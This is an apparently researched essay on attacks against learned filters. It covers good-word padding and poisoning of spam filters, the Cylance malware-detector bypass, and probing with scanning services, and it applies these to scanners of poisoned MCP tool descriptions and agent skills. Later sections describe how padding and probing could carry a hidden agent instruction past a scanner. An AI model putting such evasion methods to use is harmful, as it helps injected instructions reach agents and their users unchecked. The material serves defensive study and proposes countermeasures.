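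Graham's limit of fifteen words gives some protection. He found that a typical spam message had more than fifteen words with probabilities of 0.99. The filter would leave out a harmless word at 0.05 because it is closer to 0.5 than any of those, and it would leave out neutral words for the same reason. To change the score, a spammer would need words with probabilities of about 0.01.

Graham came across such words by accident. One spam message got through his filter because it mentioned programming languages and Morris, the name of a good friend. Somebody also emailed him a copy of *A Plan for Spam* as a test. The article was full of spam vocabulary, but it contained so many words typical of his own mail that it received the lowest possible score.

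Graham replied that spammers couldn't exploit this deliberately, because the most innocent words differ for each recipient. They are the names of a person's friends and the terms the person uses at work, which a stranger has no way of knowing. In Graham's own mail, the programming language "Lisp" was "a kind of password". His argument depends on each user's filter being trained separately. But Graham also urged AOL and Microsoft to start users on filters trained on everyone's mail. He expected individual training to make the filters diverge later, but someone who never corrected the filter would keep the shared vocabulary, which a spammer could try to guess.

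### How many good words does it take?

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tested how well such guesses work. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. They then took a very short spam message that both filters caught and added 10 to 400 words to it. At each length, they made 1,000 versions with random dictionary words and another 1,000 with words from a list of common English words.

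CRM114 never classified a padded message as legitimate. SpamBayes, which could also answer "unsure", did much worse. The table shows how many of each 1,000 messages it accepted as legitimate:

| Words added | Dictionary words | Common words | Common words, after training on the original spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 | 735 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

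Adding even 50 common words made SpamBayes classify 984 of the 1,000 messages as unsure. Training it on the original, unpadded spam helped only a little. CRM114's success shows that the weakness depends on the filter's design. Wittel and Wu suggest that CRM114 may have associated some sequences in the added text with spam, so the padding made the messages score as more likely to be spam.

According to *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), critics disputed the SpamBayes result because the test messages had very little header information (the technical details about a message's sender and route), which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. When Graham-Cumming padded a small spam message with random words, only 0.04% of the versions got through a different filter, POPFile. He also noticed that opinions on the threat tended to follow commercial interests. Two companies that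 sold other kinds of filter said padding worked, while a company with a Bayesian filter said it had little effect.

A larger experiment in 2005 helped explain the disagreement. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, used 500,000 messages that volunteers on Microsoft's Hotmail had labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained one filter for all users because each volunteer had labelled too few messages for a personal one. The experiment therefore lacked Graham's defence, as would any large service that gives everyone the same filter.

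They tested naive Bayes and a second method, maximum entropy. Both give each word a positive or negative weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and call it spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Naive Bayes derives each weight separately from the word's frequencies. Maximum entropy sets all the weights together so as to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek calculated how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through:

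| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes spam easier to catch | Makes spam easier to catch |
| Common in ordinary English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| By sending test messages to the filter | 29 | 9 |

The ranges reflect four sources of ordinary English, including news articles and old internet discussions. Random words backfired because spammers had already used so many of them that an unusual word had become a sign of spam. Words common in English but rare in spam worked far better, and a spammer could find them without any access to the filter. Words from Reuters news articles were the most effective of the four sources against naive Bayes, requiring 112 additions, but the least effective against maximum entropy, requiring 735.

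The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but a spammer who could send test messages could defeat it more easily. It gave some words very large negative weights, so a few of those words could cancel a lot of evidence that a message was spam. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with smaller weights, each attack needed 60–100% more words, but it was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. They noted that shrinking the weights further would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. A developer who picks the filter that scores best on a fixed test set could therefore pick the one that is easier to fool.

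Both filters flagged 10% of the legitimate messages, a high rate partly because the volunteers mislabelled some messages. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were more vulnerable, which matters in practice because few people would accept losing even 5% of their legitimate messages.

Retraining was the most effective defence. Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words to each spam message, drawn from lists they had built using test messages. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63–87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. They then retrained the filters on 5,000 messages, including the padded spam, and gave those messages extra weight. The retrained filters blocked at least 99.8% as much padded spam as the original filters had blocked without an attack. In most cases they did slightly better than before.

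Retraining works because a harmless word stops looking harmless once spammers overuse it. But Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters with the same word lists they had used for retraining, so the experiment shows that a filter can recover from an attack it has examples of. A spammer with a new list could still get messages through until the next retraining. The defender also needs correctly labelled examples of the new attack, and those can go out of date or come from the attacker.

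### Can a filter anticipate the next attack?

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tried to avoid this delay by working out how a spammer would respond to a filter and preparing for that response in advance. They treated the contest as a two-player game. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and blocking legitimate mail brings a much larger loss than letting spam through. The spammer gains a fixed amount, ΔU, when a spam message gets through, but loses an amount, W, by changing it.

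The game has three moves:

1. The owner trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter.
2. For each blocked message, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would get it through, and makes them only if W is less than ΔU.
3. The owner calculates what the spammer would do and builds a new filter for the mail that will result.

In the third move, the owner has to estimate how likely a spammer is to send a given message, *x′*, after disguising other messages. The new filter calculates this as

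P<sub>A</sub>(*x′* | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam),

where the sum covers every original message *x* that the spammer would send as *x′*, including *x′* itself if it needs no disguise.

Suppose a certain wording makes up 5 in every million legitimate messages but only 1 in every million undisguised spam messages. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and both errors are equally bad, an ordinary filter would let it through. Now suppose spammers could easily turn three other spam messages, each making up 4 in a million, into this wording. The total for spam becomes 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 in a million, so the new filter blocks it. In effect, the new filter is more likely to block messages that have just enough innocent material to pass the ordinary one.

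The experiments used a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Getting a message through was worth 20 units to the spammer, and changing a word cost 1 unit, so about 20 changes were affordable. In one version, the cost of an added word depended on its length instead. The table gives the results when blocking a legitimate message cost the owner ten times as much as letting a spam message through:

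| What the spammer can do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not applicable |
| Add words at a fixed cost | 481 | 93 |
| Add words at a cost based on length | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The anticipating filter missed about as many as the ordinary one had missed before the attack, and it blocked no legitimate messages in the two versions with added words. The ordinary filter did slightly better against synonyms than against added words, but the anticipating filter recovered less of the loss. This suggests that added words in tool descriptions may be easier to counter than synonyms.

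These results depend on strong assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs and rewards, the spammer knows the original filter exactly and always finds the best response, and the owner's training data is clean. The spammer doesn't realise that the owner has changed the filter. Lowd and Meek called this combination unrealistic because a real spammer would know less at first but would keep trying.

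When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, it never reached a stable state. Spammers added certain innocent words, which made those words suspicious in the next filter. The spammers then switched to other words, the abandoned ones became innocent again, and the cycle repeated. The filter that anticipated the spammers' changes did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its owner had to keep updating it.

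### Learned malware detectors and the Cylance bypass

Antivirus researchers also began training detectors on examples, hoping to find malicious programs that had no signature yet. For *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (2001), Schultz, Eskin and colleagues collected 3,265 malicious and 1,001 clean programs. They trained each detector on four-fifths of the programs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every program had been in a test set.

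For comparison, the researchers built a scanner that made signatures from the training programs. It flagged no clean programs but caught only 33.75% of the malicious programs it hadn't seen. Naive Bayes, applied to the readable text inside program files, caught 97.43% and flagged 3.80% of the clean ones. A group of six naive Bayes detectors, which used the programs' raw bytes, caught 97.76% and flagged 6.01%. At a stricter setting that flagged 0.39% of clean programs, detection fell to 65.62%.

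The comparison probably made the learned detectors look better than they were. The signature scanner was a simple one made for the experiment, because commercial products already had signatures for all the malicious samples. Most of the clean programs came from one fresh installation of Windows 98 with Microsoft Office, so a detector could do well partly by recognising Microsoft's software. In one example from the study, the text "windows" appeared 47 times in the training programs, 45 of them in clean ones.

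Schultz and colleagues thought an attacker would have to change a significant number of features to fool naive Bayes, and that changing so much of a program's byte code would be difficult and would alter its behaviour. But the "windows" example suggests that a virus writer could more easily keep the program's existing text and add text typical of clean software, just as spammers added good words.

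Kolter and Maloof (2006), in *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild*, provided a better test of detection over time. They trained several detectors on short sequences of bytes from 1,971 harmless and 1,651 malicious programs. The best detector used boosted decision trees, which combine many simple chains of yes-or-no questions. At a setting intended to flag 5% of harmless programs, it caught 98% of 291 malicious programs discovered after they had assembled the collection. However, the people who wrote these programs presumably hadn't designed them to evade the detector.

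In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber designed files to evade CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. The researchers found that the product was biased towards a popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms. The researchers copied text strings from the game's main program and appended them to malicious files. The added text didn't change what the malware did when it ran, but it greatly improved the score the product gave it.

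In a post quoted in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers wrote that the trick worked on all ten of the top malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. One of them said the analysis, the bypass and the post took about a week in total. In Cylance's own tests, the trick worked 50% of the time, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a security notice from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center. At either rate, according to the notice, attackers would need little effort because they would not have to rewrite the malware.

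Cylance released a fix three days after Skylight published its findings. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published strings from working and make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought attackers could almost certainly still get past the model by manipulating the remaining features, because machine learning models often rely too heavily on specific details. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reported in a 7 September update that the bypass still worked on the home edition. The update identified the game as Rocket League and said that many others, such as Fortnite, worked just as well.

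Cylance's designers had a sensible reason to treat popular games as safe. Their detector failed because it recognized those games by text that anyone could copy into another file, not because it had too few training examples. A learned detector is safer when it clears files based on evidence an attacker can't easily reproduce, such as a valid digital signature from the game's publisher.

### Harmless text around a poisoned description

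Personal vocabulary, which Graham relied on as a defence against spammers, offers much weaker protection for tool descriptions. Spammers had no easy access to their recipients' private mail, so Lowd and Meek had to approximate it with news articles and other public text. The author of a poisoned tool can read the descriptions on public MCP servers, which are the kind of text a scanner's developers are likely to use as harmless examples. A company could train a scanner on its own internal tools, but it may have only a few dozen, whereas Graham had thousands of messages.

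Poisoned tool descriptions also contain harmless text from the start. The calculator in Invariant Labs' demonstration had an accurate line about addition, and the tool's author could easily add details about number formats, rounding and error messages. Adding 150 words to a spam email risks putting off the reader, but a long technical description may look normal to an agent, and users often don't read it.

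Padding a tool description with too much ordinary documentation might make an agent's model less likely to follow the malicious instruction, because the model reads the whole description. Skylight's researchers didn't face this problem, since the computer never executed the strings they appended. An attacker targeting an agent has to add enough padding to mislead the scanner without weakening the attack.

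The optimised descriptions in *Spoofing the Toolbox* nearly always escaped detection, but this is only indirect evidence about the effect of padding. The result is for optimised descriptions as a whole, not for a fixed instruction surrounded by more and more harmless text.

Graham's formula doesn't carry over directly either, because many current text classifiers take account of word order and context, so four harmless words won't necessarily cancel three suspicious ones. But Cylance's neural network was far more complex than naive Bayes, and appended text still misled it. A classifier trained mostly on harmless descriptions full of parameter details and error codes could learn to treat those details as a sign of safety.

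One possible defence is to score each sentence separately and judge the description by its worst sentence, so that harmless sentences can't cancel out a harmful one. This would cause more false alarms, because every sentence is another chance for a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sentences, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag almost 10% of harmless ten-sentence descriptions. An attacker could also spread an instruction across several sentences that each look harmless, or put part of it in a parameter name.

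Scoring words by where they appear might help with parameter names. The later version of Graham's filter, described in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, gave "free" a spam probability of 98% in a subject line but only 65% in the body. A tool scanner could likewise learn that "environment" is ordinary in a deployment tool's description but odd as the name of a calculator's input.

Wittel and Wu's experiment would be easy to adapt to these scanners. A researcher could keep one malicious instruction fixed, surround it with more and more genuine tool documentation, and record at each step whether the classifier still flags the description and whether an agent still obeys the instruction.

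## Do learned filters go out of date, and can their training data be corrupted?

Both happen. A filter learns from examples of spam or malware collected at one time, and it becomes less accurate as spam and malware change. The usual remedy is to retrain it on newer examples, but some of those come from attackers, who can design them to damage the filter. Tool scanners are too new to have a long record of either problem, but in one benchmark, detectors trained on some collections of agent skills did badly on others.

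### How spam changed after filters learned to catch it

Concept drift is a change in the data over time that makes a trained detector less accurate. Some drift would happen without an opponent. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) shows that spam's share of email varied a lot over time. One recipient got about 146 spam messages a week in 2002, give or take 55. Drift is harder to handle when an opponent causes it, because spammers can check which of their messages arrive and change the ones that don't.

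Microsoft's first spam filter learned from mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, and the company then left it unchanged for many months. This worked while few people used filters. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes how the spam sent to Hotmail then changed. In 2003, 5% of it had some letters written as numeric HTML codes, which look normal on screen but hide the word from a simple filter. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 it had disappeared. Another trick was to break up a word with invisible HTML tags. There are many ways to do that, some hard to detect, and the share of spam using it rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

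In 2006, Pu and Webb looked for such patterns using rules from SpamAssassin, an open-source filter. Each rule detects one way of constructing spam. They ran 495 rules on SpamArchive, a public collection averaging 38,889 messages a month, and tracked how often each rule matched. In *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 other messages they had collected between July 2003 and August 2007.

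| What happened to the technique | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Persisted | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

In each study, about half the techniques died out, but both figures are rough. Pu and Webb didn't publish their method for sorting the techniques, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. Their method also counts a technique as extinct if it hardly ever appeared in the first place.

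Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, added the dates on which SpamAssassin's developers introduced the rules. They ran six versions of the filter, released from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The share of spam with invalid Outlook message IDs fell from 23% to 1% after SpamAssassin began checking for them, and the share with subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. HTML obfuscation, which Pu and Webb had also studied, declined after the 2004 release added rules against it. But the share with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after detection began, and fell only after 2008.

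The new rules in every release except the latest matched less spam as time passed. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers noticed the new rules and adapted. That is probably right, though some decline would have happened anyway, because developers write rules for the spam they have just seen. Goodman and colleagues report more direct evidence from Hotmail, where some techniques worked well on a broad range of old mail, but spammers had adapted within a week of the techniques being deployed.

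But old spam didn't go away. Around 41% of the messages in Guerra and colleagues' collection belonged to a group that even the 2002 release caught more often than not. Spam that the 2007 release detected best also increased in 2010. The researchers suggest that spammers had returned to an earlier tactic because the newest release, whose developers had removed 253 rules, no longer caught it well. This resembles the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' game, where words stopped counting as signs of spam after spammers abandoned them. Developers of a tool scanner therefore have good reason to keep old attacks in the training data even when nobody seems to use them any more.

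It is hard to say whether spammers or filters were winning. Goodman and colleagues report that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older. But when they tested old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no real difference to performance. Spammers may have been rotating through their tricks without making overall progress.

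### How a test can hide drift

Many studies of malware detectors would have missed this kind of ageing. A common procedure is to pool several years of samples, shuffle them, train on one part and test on the rest. A detector tested on a program from March may then have learned from a variant that appeared in June, which could never happen in use. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) calls this temporal bias and argues that it helped to inflate the published scores of Android malware detectors, some of which reached an F1 of 0.99. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious, and a perfect detector scores 1.

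The other cause they identify is spatial bias, an unrealistic mix of malicious and harmless samples. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and flags 5% of harmless programs. If half the test programs are malicious, its F1 is 0.95. If one in ten is malicious, its F1 drops to 0.79, because a larger share of its warnings are false. At 2%, roughly the rate of confirmed malicious payloads in the skill marketplaces described earlier, its F1 is 0.43.

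Pendlebury and colleagues proposed experimental rules that remove both biases, and built them into a program for evaluating detectors. They used it to test three published detectors on 129,000 Android apps from a period of more than three years. An extended version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even regularly retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. Detectors can still do well in time-ordered tests, as Kolter and Maloof's did on malware discovered later. How quickly a detector goes out of date depends on how much attackers change what they do, and an evaluator can only find out by testing on later samples.

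### How a spammer can damage the filter itself

Retraining a spam filter requires fresh examples, and many of those come from spammers. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how a spammer could use this to attack the filter. The attack, called poisoning, changes what the filter learns, whereas padding a message with good words only gets that message through. It aims to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that the user turns it off.

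In what Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack, a spammer sends messages containing a huge number of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter, which then associates those words with spam. The spammer doesn't need access to the filter or any mislabelled mail.

The attack targeted SpamBayes, which starts from the same ratio as Graham's filter but counts each message containing a word once, however often the word occurs in it. Suppose somebody trains it on 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "agenda" appears in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. Its score is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.02) = 0.09, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. If 101 attack messages containing the word are then added to the spam, it appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.52. Rarer words change even more. The same attack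 would raise the score of a word that had appeared in ten legitimate messages and no spam from 0 to 0.91, making it strong evidence of spam.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection based on email from Enron. With 10,000 training messages, 101 attack messages (about 1%) were enough to make SpamBayes useless to most people. The version that used 90,000 common words from Usenet discussions made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

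The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because each message was very long. At 2% of the training mail, the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages combined. A limit on message length would have made this particular attack much harder.

A focused attack is less conspicuous. A company that wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid for a contract could send the customer spam containing words it expects in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products. In the experiment, the attacker sent 300 messages to a user with 5,000 training messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification of it changed in 60% of cases. That figure is approximate because there were only 20 target messages.

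The best defence was to measure what each message did to the filter before accepting it for training, which the researchers called Reject On Negative Impact. It works as follows:

1. Draw a small training set of 20 messages and a test set of 50 from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare their mistakes on the test set.
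4. Repeat this with five different draws, and reject the new message if it causes too many extra mistakes on average.

Each dictionary attack message made the filter recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam reduced the number by at most 4.4. A cutoff between these values removed every attack message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. But the defence couldn't identify focused attacks, because they harm a message that hasn't arrived yet and may have no visible effect on the test set. Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's score thresholds after a dictionary attack. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all the real spam as "unsure".

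These experiments assume that people always label the attacker's messages as spam. An attacker who got some of them labelled as legitimate could teach the filter to let spam through. The researchers expected this attack to be more powerful but didn't test it.

The dictionary attack also suggests a risk in retraining on padded spam, which worked well for Lowd and Meek. The added words also appear in legitimate mail, so a spammer who keeps padding messages may unintentionally cause some of the same damage.

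### Where skill scanners get their examples

To train a scanner on malicious skills, a developer first needs reliably labeled examples. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of getting them. In one, a research team took real marketplace skills, used static analysis (inspection without running anything) to pick out suspicious ones, and ran those in isolated containers. Two researchers then reviewed the logs and code and decided which skills were malicious. Any malicious skill that the static analysis missed would never have reached the reviewers, and a detector trained on the results could miss similar skills.

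The other way is to generate the attacks. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and includes a generated attack only if it behaved as expected when run in a sandbox. The labels are therefore well supported, but real attacks may be written differently from the generated ones.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a confusingly similar name, combined 13 public collections, including that one. Eleven of them supplied 8,414 usable malicious skills, and 7,539 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They sorted these into 4,588 families of similarly structured skills. The families don't identify attackers, so they can't show how many skills came from the same campaign. The researchers also left out 34 skills that one collection labeled malicious and another labeled harmless. The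 final benchmark has 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills.

The malicious records are less varied than you would expect from the number of collections. MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench supplied 81% of them. The three collections made up entirely of malicious skills found in the wild supplied only 360, or about 4%, though some of the mixed collections also contain skills found in the wild.

Wang and colleagues trained three simple text classifiers on the benchmark and divided the data in three different ways. The figures here are for the best classifier, a linear model that gives each word a weight. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for malicious and harmless skills.

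| How the researchers divided the skills | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.932 |
| With each family of malicious skills kept on one side | 0.916 |
| With three whole collections reserved for testing | 0.665 |

Near-copies of the same attack therefore had little effect on the results, but the classifier did much worse on unfamiliar collections. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills in the three reserved collections, but it also flagged 340 of the 545 harmless ones (62.4%), compared with 9.4% in the random test. About 70% of the skills it flagged in the reserved collections were malicious, but so were 61% of all the skills there, so a warning added very little information.

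The training data is a likely explanation. With those three collections set aside, about 97% of the remaining harmless skills came from SkillTrustBench. The classifier could have learned that harmless skills look like the ones in SkillTrustBench and to flag anything else. Giving the classes and sources more equal weight reduced the false positive rate to 43.3%, which is still far too high for a marketplace.

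Fixed scanners had the opposite problem on the same skills. Cisco's scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged about 1% of the harmless skills or fewer, but caught only 2.5% and 0% of the malicious ones, respectively. Wang and colleagues ran both scanners without language models and gave them only each skill's main instruction text, so this isn't a fair test of the full products.

The classifiers also read only prose, not scripts, so their results are more relevant to tool descriptions than most research on skills is. Tool descriptions are usually much shorter than skills, so the exact figures probably won't carry over. The test also doesn't measure drift, because it separates skills by collection, not by date, and the collections differ in their authors, labelling and types of attack. Still, it suggests that a scanner could go out of date without any new attacks. If honest developers began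 to write tool descriptions in a new style, a classifier trained on the old style might flag many of them.

Tool scanners also have to deal with changes in the agents. A description that manipulated the models of early 2025 may not affect a current one, and a new model may follow wording that older models ignored. Labels based on an agent's behavior in a sandbox can therefore become wrong even if nobody edits the description.

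### Could attackers poison a scanner through user reports?

Attackers could corrupt a scanner's training data if the marketplace trains it on reports without checking them. The number of items needed isn't much of an obstacle, since one percent of MaliciousSkillBench is 97 skills and attackers have already published hundreds on ClawHub. A marketplace can prevent the crudest dictionary attack by limiting the length of descriptions, although an attacker could spread the words over many tools.

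A focused attack seems more plausible. Someone who wanted to remove a competitor's calendar tool from a marketplace could publish several malicious tools whose descriptions copy its wording. Users would correctly report them, and the scanner would learn to treat the competitor's wording as a sign of a malicious tool. Unlike the attacker in Nelson and colleagues' work, this one wouldn't have to guess any words, because the competitor's description is public. False reports from fake accounts could have the same effect, and false approvals could teach the scanner to treat a malicious tool's wording as safe.

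Hotmail collected feedback in a way that limited how much fake accounts could corrupt its training data. It asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received as spam or good. Because volunteers labeled messages only when Hotmail asked, a spammer with a few dozen accounts would have contributed only a tiny share of the labels. With an ordinary report button, the person reporting chooses the target. A new tool with ten users may get only one or two reports, so a few fake accounts could decide its label.

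Scanners that use a general-purpose language model to classify tools are less exposed, as long as nobody retrains the model on reports or adds them to its prompt. A marketplace with a trained classifier could use reports only to decide which tools a person should examine, and train on that person's conclusions. This would keep false reports out of the training data, but not the copied calendar tool, whose label is correct. The review would also take time, and Hotmail's experience suggests that attackers may need only a week to adapt.

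## Do attackers test their work against the scanner first?

Malware authors test their work against scanners often enough to support businesses that sell them the means to do it. An attacker who can easily get a detector's verdicts can keep changing a file until a version passes, which is called probing. In *CAMP*, a paper on a Google system that judges downloads by reputation, Rajab, Ballard and colleagues wrote that antivirus engines "provide an oracle to malware authors", meaning something that answers questions on demand without revealing how it got the answers. They cite a study in which major antivirus engines detected only 35% to 70% of recent malware. The missed detections are probably due partly to probing and partly to the time it takes to write and distribute new signatures.

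Attackers can probe tool scanners in the same way, and more cheaply, because several of the scanners run on anybody's computer.

### Testing services for malware authors

Victims use many different antivirus products, so a malware author wants to test against all of them. VirusTotal checks files with more than 70 scanners for free. But testing there also exposes the malware to defenders. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, VirusTotal shares the results with the scanner companies, which use them to improve their products, and may give the file itself to premium customers.

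Scan4You sold the same kind of test without the sharing. It started in 2009 and became one of the largest services of its type, according to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, which suggests that some of these services began as internal tools of criminal groups. Customers paid a fee, and Scan4You promised not to pass their files to the antivirus industry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes what two of its customers did:

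- One tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from American stores. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million.
- Another used the service while developing Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. The developer connected Scan4You directly to the Citadel toolkit, so testing became part of making the malware.

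Police arrested the two operators, Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs, in Latvia in 2017. Martisevs pleaded guilty in March 2018, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Operator of VirusTotal Like Malware-Scanning Service Jailed for 14 Years*. A jury convicted Bondars that May, and a judge later found a loss of $20.5 billion and sentenced him to 14 years in prison. These figures don't show how much harm the testing itself added, since the same customers would presumably have attacked anyway with malware that antivirus programs caught more often.

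Other services continued, including AVCheck, which Dutch, Finnish and American authorities shut down on 27 May 2025. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest in the world and says criminals used it to check, before attacking, whether virus scanners would detect their malware. The investigation also covered two related services, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru, which disguised malware for a fee, so a customer could buy a disguise from one of them and test it on AVCheck.

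American investigators made undercover purchases from the seized sites to confirm the sites' purpose, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. SecurityWeek reported that AVCheck's database contained email addresses and other data linking it to known ransomware groups. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport in January 2026 on suspicion of running AVCheck.

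VirusTotal offers private scans to paying customers and usually deletes the files after 24 hours, but VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* states that these scans leave out the antivirus verdicts. An attacker who paid for one would still learn something from the results it includes, which come from sandboxes and from rules that other users have written.

Attackers who poison tool descriptions have less need for a service like Scan4You, because they can run open-source scanners such as SkillSpector on their own computers, where nobody else sees the failed attempts. Defenders would get a record of the attempts only from the checks that Snyk and Cisco run on their own servers.

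### What feedback was worth to a spammer

Spam offers a rare direct comparison between attacking with and without feedback. Without feedback, almost none of the spam that Graham-Cumming padded with random words in 2004 got past POPFile, a filter he had written himself. The version with feedback worked as follows:

1. Add random words to the spam and send it to a POPFile user.
2. Include a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches when it displays the message. The request tells the sender that the message got through.
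3. Train a second Bayesian filter on the added words, using the web bug's reports.
4. Repeat until the second filter has found words that reliably help.

After sending 10,000 messages to one user, Graham-Cumming had found a small set of words that could get a spam message delivered. An attacker could therefore guess the innocent vocabulary that Graham had compared to a password, if the filter's responses kept showing whether each guess was right.

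Sending 10,000 messages to sell something to one person isn't worth the effort, but Wittel and Wu pointed out that it might be against a large group sharing one filter configuration. They also noted that a spammer could test messages through an account inside the organisation. A tool marketplace is in a similar position because all its users share the same scanner, and anyone who can publish a tool can get a verdict from it.

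In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood welcomed a simple remedy for web bugs, a Windows update that made Outlook Express block images from senders who weren't in the user's address book. Spammers could no longer get reports from other people's mailboxes, but they could still get them from accounts they owned.

Cutting off feedback also doesn't help much if an attacker can find the innocent words another way. In a newsgroup discussion, someone suggested collecting words from web pages and old posts that mentioned the recipient's email address. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this, and that his filter treated around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his address as purely innocent. The method was less effective than feedback, but it was practical and required no test messages.

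### How many queries does it take?

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how much an attacker can achieve when the only feedback from a filter is "spam" or "not spam". The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and tries to get the blocked message past the filter by changing as few words as possible. The attacker tests each version by sending it to a test account.

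They proved that the attacker can do this efficiently against a linear filter, meaning one that adds up word weights, as naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters do. The method is:

1. Treat the passing message as the spam message plus a long list of changes, in which each change adds or removes one word.
2. Undo one change and send the result. If it still passes, leave that change out for good. Go through the whole list this way.
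3. Try to replace two of the remaining changes with a single new one, and keep the replacement if the message still passes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither shortens the list.

Suppose a message's score must fall by 10 points to pass the filter, and the attacker has found five changes worth 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2 points. Together they lower the score by 11, so the message passes, but undoing any one of them would get it blocked. The attacker then finds a new word worth 5 points and replaces two of the 2-point changes with it, which brings the total to 12. The attacker can now drop another 2-point change. Replacing the remaining 3-point and 2-point changes with another 5-point word leaves two changes, worth exactly 10 points.

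When the method stops, the list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one. If a list less than half as long existed, its most valuable change would be worth more than the two least valuable changes on the attacker's list combined, and the attacker would have found the swap in step 3. The number of queries is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the number of words. Trying every combination would take 2<sup>n</sup> queries for n words.

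An attacker only needs to get one message past the filter, which is much easier than reconstructing it. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, so learning the whole filter this way could be impractical.

They tried an optimised version of the method on filters trained with the Hotmail messages from their other study, running it 1,000 times for each filter and word list:

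| Words the attacker could change | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
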